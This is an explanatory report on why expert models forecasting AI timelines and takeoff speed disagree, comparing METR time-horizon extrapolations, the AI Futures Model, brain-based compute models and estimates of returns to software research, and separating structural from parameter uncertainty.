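# What disagreement among expert AI risk models reveals about structural uncertainty

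## What the models forecast, and how inputs differ from structure

Researchers build quantitative models to forecast when very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Some work at universities and think tanks. Others work at small specialist organisations such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do; Epoch AI, which studies the drivers of AI progress; and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios. They use much the same data, but their answers to the same question can differ by decades.

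Two models can agree on every number they have in common and still differ in form, meaning which quantities they include and which equations link those quantities. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which form is right. The spread of a set of models is the range of answers they give to one question. A wide spread may indicate large structural uncertainty, depending on where the spread comes from.

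### When, how fast, how likely

The output of a timeline model is a timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. The stated capability matters a great deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Modellers therefore name their milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out a ladder of them, and METR has taken up several of the terms:

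- Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI can fully automate AI research, so the company no longer needs human researchers for it.
- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI matches or beats the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): the lead of AI over the best humans is twice the lead of the best humans over the median professional, again at nearly every cognitive task.

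Takeoff models start roughly where timeline models stop. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates much of AI research to AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The main question is whether AI that improves AI makes each further improvement come sooner, or whether new ideas get harder to find fast enough to cancel the gain. A good timeline model may not address this question. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) stops at AC or SAR because it does not model research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments, as a separate quantity.

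Models of catastrophe estimate a probability instead of a date. The modeller breaks the path to disaster into events, assigns each a probability and combines those probabilities. A conjunctive model assumes that several steps must all go wrong, while a disjunctive model assumes that any one of several failures is enough. Timelines and takeoff also matter, since a fast takeoff leaves people less time to notice and repair a fault. Most of the probabilities are judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

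### The scales the modellers use

A timeline model needs a scale on which to place both today's AI and the milestone. The best known is the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI six times on every task. Long tasks defeat an AI more often than short ones, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to that decline. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, write the curve as

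p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task, t is the task's length, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so an AI has a 50% chance of success on a task as long as its horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, so the chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a newcomer with little background doing a clean, self-contained task, and most paid work is messier.

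Effective compute measures the inputs to AI by multiplying training computation by gains in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that an innovation that lets developers reach the same capability with a third of the computation is worth as much as tripling the computation. In METR's simpler model, computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, so effective compute initially grows about thirteenfold a year.

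The AI Futures Project linked the two scales by using time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AC will need. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added other anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their preferred anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding.

### Data, parameters and structure

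The simplest timeline model is a straight line through METR's chart. Its input data are the release dates and time horizons of a list of AI systems. Its structure is the rule that the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the date, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Its parameter is the length of that interval. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a model whose form one takes as given. Uncertainty about whether the line should be straight, or whether the horizon should be plotted against the date at all, is structural.

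A forecast from such a model can fail in four ways. One is chance, since a lucky discovery or a war over chip factories would move the date even if the model's equations and numbers were right.

Parameter errors are the easiest kind to fix with new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives a typical example. After METR enlarged its set of tasks and tested newer systems, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, but they did not change the equations.

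Errors in a model's structure are harder to see from inside the model than errors in its inputs. The AI Futures Project found a structural error in its earlier timelines model, the one behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the equations left out diminishing returns to software research, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The project had not realised it was assuming this. Better estimates of the numbers already in the model would not have exposed the error, because what was missing was a relation between them.

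Mistakes can also push two forecasts apart, and that part of the gap doesn't reflect ignorance about AI. The same *AI 2027* model had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up from AI between the present and its coding milestone. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the regularization (a statistical device that keeps a fitted curve from following noise) behind its published horizons.

Whether an uncertainty concerns a parameter or the model's structure depends on the model. If a modeller fixes the doubling time, the possibility that doublings speed up lies outside the model, so it is a structural uncertainty. If the modeller adds a number for how much each doubling differs from the last, the same possibility becomes a parameter uncertainty. The AI Futures Model includes such a number, which *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* calls d. According to that paper, growth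 is superexponential when d is below 1 (each doubling comes easier than the one before), exponential when d is 1, and slower than exponential when d is above 1. Even with this parameter, the model leaves out some possibilities. For example, a new training method might suddenly change the slope, which no single value of d can describe.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are made up but close to real ones. An AI has a time horizon of 16 hours. The last doubling took 4 months, and the next will too. The milestone is 10 doublings away, at about 16,400 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

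If every doubling takes 4 months, the wait for ten doublings is 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is about 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, about 64. In general, n doublings take a(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months, where a is the length of the next doubling and d is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. The table gives the wait in months.

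| Doublings needed | Each 10% shorter | Each 4 months | Each 10% longer | Gap between shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 12 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 20 | 24.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 26 | 40 | 64 | 38 |
| 20 | 35 | 80 | 229 | 194 |

Doubling the distance from 10 to 20 multiplies the gap by five. On the shortening curve, the doublings take no more than 40 months in total, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 40.

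Some forecasters count that in the curve's favour. They argue that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the trend must at some point shoot upward if such an AI ever arrives. AI that speeds up AI research would also bend the curve upward. But the supply of chips, energy, money and recruits may grow more slowly than it has recently, which would lengthen the doubling times. In METR's analysis of the full AI Futures Model, where d acts on effective compute instead of calendar time, changing d alone could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

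The number of doublings is at least as uncertain as their length. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one author asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough for an AC, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, one month is between three and four doublings above 16 hours, and 100 years is nearly fourteen. The choice of curve barely matters if one month is enough, but it matters more than anything else in the example if the horizon has to be 100 years.

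### How little the data separate the curves

After one year, the steady curve in the example reaches a horizon of 128 hours, the shortening curve about 170 and the lengthening curve about 107. To tell them apart, METR would have to measure horizons of that length to within about 20%. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it was using in mid-2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks also cost more to build and to time.

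The record so far doesn't establish which curve is right either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days around the later figure. That is 3.5 to 5.3 months, a range that includes a doubling time of 4 months as well as times 10% shorter and 10% longer. The drop from 196 to 131 days may be acceleration, but *METR Time Horizons* (2026) offers another explanation, that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and would run out of room to do so. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 but allowed that growth might speed up instead.

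*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to the measurements and finds that they fit equally well but produce different forecasts. For the date at which the horizon reaches 125 years, a straight line on the logarithmic scale gives a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while a line that bends upward gives July 2028 to March 2032.

Later data can rule out some curves. Ge and his co-authors fitted a sigmoid, which climbs steeply and then levels off, to data through November 2025, and put its steepest point at 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its final height at that point, so the curve implied a ceiling of a few hours. The plateau did not come. By May 2026, METR was posting a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alongside its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Ge and his colleagues had offered the curve to show how fragile exponential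 forecasts are, and its failure does not rule out their richer model. That model treats progress as the product of several sigmoids, one for each new technique, so progress keeps looking exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving.

Errors in the data affect the forecasts relatively little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less robust, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the example, such a shift adds or removes about 1.2 doublings, or five months at a steady pace. METR's interval for the doubling time has a larger effect, since ten doublings take 35 months at 107 days each and 53 months at 161 days. That 18-month range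 is parameter uncertainty, and it grows in proportion to the number of doublings. The gap between the curves is 38 months at ten doublings and grows much faster. The example's 10% change in each successive doubling time is arbitrary. With 5%, the gap at ten doublings is also about 18 months, but at twenty it is 81 months, compared with 35 from the uncertainty in the doubling time.

Measuring AI progress in doublings of the time horizon is itself a structural choice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the quick doublings of recent years may have come from AI moving through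 the range where difficulty hardly rises.

### Three readings of the spread

In the example, all three curves have the same starting point, next doubling and milestone, so the whole gap between 26 and 64 months comes from structure. On one reading, the spread among published models also comes mostly from structure. If so, each model is an attempt at the right form, and the spread in their forecasts shows roughly how uncertain that form is.

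Another reading is that the spread of forecasts is too narrow. Modellers borrow one another's equations and extrapolate the same METR measurements, and a wrong assumption that they all share does not widen the range of their forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report a surprise consistent with this reading in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR's estimates in autumn 2026 implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that pace a less than 4% chance. Badly chosen parameters could also explain the discrepancy.

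The remaining possibility is that the spread mostly reflects factors such as definitions of the milestone, prior beliefs and personal judgement, rather than structure. In the August 2026 forecast, the three authors worked with the same model, but their median dates for an AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and the dates by which they were 90% sure of one ranged from 2030 to 2070. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about timelines, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different views.

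## Why timeline models with similar inputs give different dates

Five of the best-known timeline models put their milestones at dates between 2027 and 2050, although all five treat AI progress as the joint result of more computing power and better software. This 23-year range is a poor measure of structural uncertainty because the models came out over a span of more than five years, used different data, and don't all forecast the same event.

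Two revisions make it easier to separate the causes. In one, the modellers rebuilt their equations and estimated how far each change moved the date. In the other, the equations stayed the same and only the numbers changed.

### Models that start from the human brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report starts from an estimate of how much computation it would take to train the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Cotra forecast effective compute by estimating how fast algorithms would improve and converting that improvement into an equivalent amount of extra training computation. The report predicts AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution when effective compute reaches the amount required for training. Cotra's median date was 2050.

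If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the calculation fits on one line:

years to wait = (log₁₀ C* − log₁₀ C₀) / g

Here C* is the effective compute the milestone requires, C₀ is the effective compute of today's largest training run, and g is the annual growth in effective compute, in powers of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the milestone requires a billion times today's level. The wait is about 19 years if effective compute triples every year and nine years if it grows tenfold. A thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about six years in the first case and three in the second. Faster growth therefore shortens the wait and reduces the effect of an error in the requirement.

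Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) keeps the brain-based requirement and adds an economy in which AI helps build its successors. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term. Their outputs determine how much capital, compute and automation the economy has in the next time step. The modeller fixes the paths of labour and productivity in advance.

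Economists call functions of this type constant elasticity of substitution functions. With only two inputs, K and L, such a function is

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output and a is the weight on the first input. When ρ is 1, more of one input fully makes up for a lack of the other. When ρ is far below zero, output depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer. This is how a model can allow for bottlenecks: a flood of cheap AI labour adds little to research if there are too few chips to run the experiments.

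Davidson split research into many tasks and estimated the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do them all. As AI crosses this gap, it contributes more to research, which raises software efficiency and therefore the effective compute of the next training run. With Davidson's preferred settings, the model gave a date of about 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. Epoch AI later built GATE, which has the same kind of brain-based requirement and automation loop and gives 2034 at its median parameters.

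Even a single model can give different dates. Running the Full Takeoff Model many times with parameters drawn at random from their plausible ranges gives a median AGI date of 2045, five years later than a single run with Davidson's preferred values. The dates differ because unfavorable parameter values can delay AGI by far more than favorable ones can hasten it.

### Models that start from a benchmark

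The two later models use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is enough. Their papers argue that the performance of actual AI systems is now better evidence for this than comparisons with the brain.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), produced with forecasters from the company FutureSearch, provides the timelines behind *AI 2027*. Its milestone is a superhuman coder, an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, which only needs to replace the coding staff.

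The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, the level of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Reaching that median requires about 16 doublings, the first taking 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, 45% that each would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. He then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

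On these median numbers, the wait from March 2025 would be about 76 months with steady doublings and about 40 with shortening ones. The last step accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's median estimates were that AI multiplied the pace of software research by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. He counted software as half of AI progress. With these speed-ups, the model gives September 2028 for steady doublings and January 2027 for shortening ones. The speed-ups cut the wait by almost half in both cases, and the date depends heavily on how the modeller assumes the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5.

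Their other method starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research engineering problems. It then adds up the months needed to close the remaining gaps to real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. He made both forecasts in the same month and for the same milestone, so most of the 16-month difference comes from the form of the model. Lifland gave more weight to the second method because he preferred modelling the gaps to accounting for them by raising the required horizon.

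The AI Futures Model of December 2025 represents AI progress as a feedback loop. Its inputs include forecasts of a leading company's computing power and workforce. The model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, then extrapolates METR's trend along effective compute instead of calendar time to estimate how much an Automated Coder needs. Before that point, AI already does part of the coding, so the company can run experiments faster, within the limits of its chips. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The results raise software efficiency, which in turn raises effective compute. With Lifland's median parameters, the model gives a date of December 2031 for the superhuman coder.

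| | Cotra | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI 2027, time-horizon method | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | | | |
| Growth in computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Progress in software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR's time horizons | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Structure** | | | | | |
| What sets the requirement | Training a brain | Training a brain | Training a brain | A horizon judged sufficient | Effective compute at such a horizon |
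| AI speeds up AI research | No | Yes, task by task | Yes, task by task | Yes, by a rising multiplier | Yes, through coding and research taste |
| Software research gets harder | Not modelled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips for experiments limit research | Not modelled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Result** | | | | | |
| Milestone | Transformative AI | All cognitive labour | AGI | Superhuman coder | Superhuman coder |
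| Date | 2050 | About 2040 | 2034 | January 2027 | December 2031 |

### Five years between two versions of one model

The move from January 2027 to December 2031 is the best-documented change in a timeline model's forecast. Both dates come from single runs with Lifland's median parameters, and doublings get shorter in both. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* reports that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others instead compared the old model's most likely year with the new model's run with median parameters. The most likely year was earlier than the old median, so part of the delay they reported came from mixing two statistics.

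The AI Futures Project divided the five years among four changes. The last column sorts them by kind.

| Change | Delay | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | About 1 year | Parameters |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | About 1 year | Inputs |
| Computing power for experiments added to the equations | About 1 year | Structure |
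| Smaller effect of automation before the superhuman coder | About 2 years | Structure and error |

Much of the difference in the first row comes from new data. Time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old median parameters implied, which accounts for 0.6 years of the difference. The third row clearly reflects a difference in model structure. The April 2025 equations assumed that research progress depended only on labour, so any labour that AI added translated fully into progress.

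The fourth row mixes several things, including a structural error in the April 2025 equations, which neglected diminishing returns. In the Full Takeoff Model and Lifland's May 2025 revision, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same gain in software efficiency. Suppose cumulative effort doubles every year, and AI then permanently doubles the rate at which a company adds to it. After two years the total is seven times its starting value instead of four, which puts the company about ten months ahead of where it would have been, and its lead never exceeds one year. Under the April 2025 equations, it would be two years ahead after two years and ten years ahead after ten.

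The rest of the fourth row comes from weaker early speed-ups. The project attributes half of the difference in early speed-ups between the two models to a bug in the code and half to a deliberate choice of a more optimistic interpolation. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, so that AI would make software research 1.87 times as fast halfway to the superhuman coder. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead, which produced 3.06.

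The project doesn't divide the two years between diminishing returns and weaker speed-ups, so the bug could account for at most one year. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that it changed the original model's median by about nine months. Structure therefore accounts for between two and three of the five years, which is more than the parameters and inputs account for together if the bug's share was small.

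These shares are rough, because the project gives most of them only to about the nearest year and because the same change can have a different effect in a different model. In Lifland's May 2025 revisions, allowing for diminishing returns delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and by eight months in the other method.

The five-year figure also doesn't reflect the effect of a structural assumption that both versions share, that doublings get shorter over time. If the project had started from the old model's run with steady doublings, the forecast would have moved by 3.25 years. The choice of curve matters even more in the new model. When Kokotajlo switched his version to steady doublings and kept everything else fixed, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034, which is about as large as the shift from all the modellers' revisions combined.

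### Old equations with new numbers

After the Full Takeoff Model was published, computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected. With the newer figures, the same equations give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. New inputs alone moved the date by about a decade, at least three times as far as the structural changes moved the AI 2027 model's date.

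With data of similar age, the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model give dates between the late 2020s and 2034. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computing power now generally centre on the 2030s. Much of the gap between 2050 or 2040 and the more recent forecasts therefore reflects when the forecasts were made.

The updated dates agree less than they seem to, however. The Full Takeoff Model's date is for AI that can do all cognitive labour, while the AI Futures Model's date of December 2031 is for coding alone. If the two models implied the same pace of progress, the first date would come well after the second, but it comes at about the same time or earlier. This is a sign of structural disagreement that can't be seen from the spread of dates.

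### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 model, mainly of the curve whose doubling times get shorter. The AI Futures Project published its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* late that year.

titotal objected that the curve reaches an infinite horizon on a date that has nothing to do with how capable AI is now. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, all the doublings together take 45 months, whether AI starts from a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

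The modellers replied that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also lengthening the doubling time. In their view, doublings get easier because AI has become more capable, so a weaker AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings are slower. With the model's own numbers, AI with a horizon of one millisecond would need about three years for its next doubling and 30 years to reach an infinite horizon. This answers the objection, but it also means that one cannot vary the starting horizon and the doubling time independently.

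titotal had also run the model backwards. For earlier years it implied that AI multiplied the speed of research by less than 1, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down. This turned out to be the interpolation bug, and the project paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. After the repair the shortening curve matched past horizons much better and the steady one matched them worse. The modellers put the good match down largely to luck, since they hadn't tested it before publication.

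The two sides ended further apart on how much weight to give the shortening curve. The project accepted that its original case was thin and withdrew one argument, but concluded that a 45% weight had been too low. It argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. It also argued that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another.

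Lifland tried to put numbers on this intuition before checking what they would imply for the curve. He compared the step from one-hour to four-hour tasks with the step from one-week to four-week tasks, and his answer implied that each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave a ratio of about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with a constant ratio of 0.93, and after 15 months with 0.7. No single ratio fits both of his estimates, even though he is the curve's main defender. He kept the simple form, with a median ratio of 0.92, because 0.7 fitted the past badly and he had found no better curve that was equally simple.

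The two sides agreed that many curves fit the record and that a widely shared chart had been a mistake. The project had drawn the chart's curve separately instead of taking it from the model, and that curve had a bug of its own. titotal thought the model was too complicated for so few data points. The project answered that forecasters who leave out an important factor have to adjust for it by intuition anyway, which is harder for others to check. That is a fair reason to include a factor, but it doesn't support the particular equation chosen for it.

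Corrections from two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and a few from the project itself moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Of those 27 months, 18 match the May 2025 revisions, the largest of which was the allowance for diminishing returns, and the other nine match the bug. Outside critics were good at finding errors and missing relations, but they did not settle the shape of the curve.

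### Testing the curves on data they had not seen

A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April 2026, researchers therefore compared curves by how well they predicted later results. They used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale;
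- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that they built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which AI gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and has no outside tools.

They fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models (AI that works through a problem in writing before it answers) and one for the rest. A third was a line that could break wherever a break best fit the data. The other five bent upward, ranging from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

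The test imitates a forecaster who updates as new data arrive. For METR's horizons, the researchers fitted each curve to the data up to January 2024, measured its errors on later data, then added one data point and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve ranked first.

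Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The pair of lines fit those three best, with a jump in performance when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. For any single measure, several upward-bending curves fit about as well, so Epoch could not determine the rate of growth. A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. That may be because companies haven't trained their models for such constrained conditions, but a break would also be hard to detect with only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

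This is good evidence that the recent speed-up is real, but weaker evidence about which curve to use in a timeline model. Six months covers one or two doublings of the time horizon, and curves that give dates decades apart are still close together over that period. The winning pair of lines also relies partly on hindsight, since a forecaster working before the first reasoning models came out in 2024 could not have drawn the second line. The AI 2027 curve was not among the eight. It reaches infinity on a definite date, as the hyperbola does, but follows a different path.

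Still, the result affects the date, because a pair of lines means that the trend changed slope once rather than continuing to bend. Kokotajlo had worked out dates for both cases in his version of the AI Futures Model. The bending curve put the Automated Coder in about 2029. A steady trend put it in 2030 with the recent doubling time of about four months, and in 2034 with the older, slower pace. So if the faster pace lasts, the bend changes the date by only about a year. Kokotajlo doubted that he could hold the other parameters fixed in this comparison, because changing the curve may also require changing the horizon that counts as enough.

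Lifland and colleagues now prefer to anchor the model to coding uplift, which makes its forecast depend less on the shape of the trend. They extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings and takes 21 months. Because so few doublings are needed, the wait changes only to 18 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or to 25 months if each takes 10% more.

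Another new anchor is the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo found that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence because he chose the parameters for all three, the rest of the model stayed the same, and the team acknowledged that existing views might have influenced its choices.

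Present-day uplift is also hard to measure. METR's study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, a result METR believed was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at a factor of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the wait is 33 months if uplift starts at 1.2 and 13 months if it starts at 4. The uplift method thus replaces most of the argument about the curve's shape with an argument about a number that researchers can at least try to measure.

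## Why takeoff models disagree about speed

Once AI can automate AI research, the speed of progress depends on a feedback loop. Forecasts range from superintelligence within months to a burst of progress that fades until the AI developer gets more chips. The simulations the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 alone cover this whole range.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop in two steps. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, because a company can run many copies of it, and the larger workforce produces still better AI. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and on one benchmark AI used about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million AI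 researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Part of the loop is already running. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Several things slow the loop down. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and long training runs take months however clever the researchers are. Takeoff models differ in which of these they include and in the equations they use for them. The two structural questions that matter most are whether each doubling of progress takes less time than the last and whether abundant AI labour can replace scarce computing power for experiments.

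### Whether each doubling takes less time than the last

Suppose AI has taken over all the research at a company, and each doubling of its uplift takes b times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months and b is 0.7, any number of doublings will fit within about 13 months. If b is 1.2, ten doublings take about 104 months, compared with 40 if each took 4 months.

Whether b is above or below 1 depends on how fast the workforce grows compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

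dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra labour helps, given that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

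Researchers call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to software research. When r is 2, doubling the cumulative research effort quadruples software efficiency. The AI Futures Project converts r into b with the formula b = 2^(1/r − 1), so b is below 1 when r is above 1.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with progress in several fields of AI. Ege Erdil and colleagues did a similar calculation for computer chess in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* starts with the decline in computation AI needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, pools this with three estimates of training efficiency, and divides the result by the growth in AI companies' staff.

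| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | b at the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Efficiency of AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |

Chan and colleagues worked out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean for speed. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The formula for b gives 0.82 for the same λ and β because b is the ratio for doublings of uplift rather than software quality, though the two ratios always fall on the same side of 1.

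These estimates are uncertain. A count of papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that came from computer vision. Including slower-growing academic research would probably raise r. But computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software advances only help at large scale, so r could be much lower if computing power stopped growing.

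Another problem is that economists developed the equation for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies, as Ho and Whitfill point out, that enough AI researchers would produce almost unlimited progress in five minutes. But real experiments take time. In the example with b at 0.7, the second doubling takes 2.8 months, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. To keep to that schedule, the company would have to improve models without retraining them from scratch, or make training much shorter.

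### More researchers or better ones

The AI 2027 takeoff model used a b of about 0.7. Its modellers derived r from a single judgement, their estimate of how long human researchers alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that could replace them. The model used an r of 2.77 at some points and 1.56 at others, which corresponds to a b between 0.64 and 0.78.

Its successor, the AI Futures Model, has a median b of 1.2, so research taste alone does not produce a runaway loop in the median case. But b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The modellers now calculate it from three quantities:

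- how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one;
- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows;
- how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Most of the change from 0.7 to 1.2 comes from the rate at which AI's research taste improves. Nobody has a long record of AI's research taste itself, so the AI Futures Project estimated that rate from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures.

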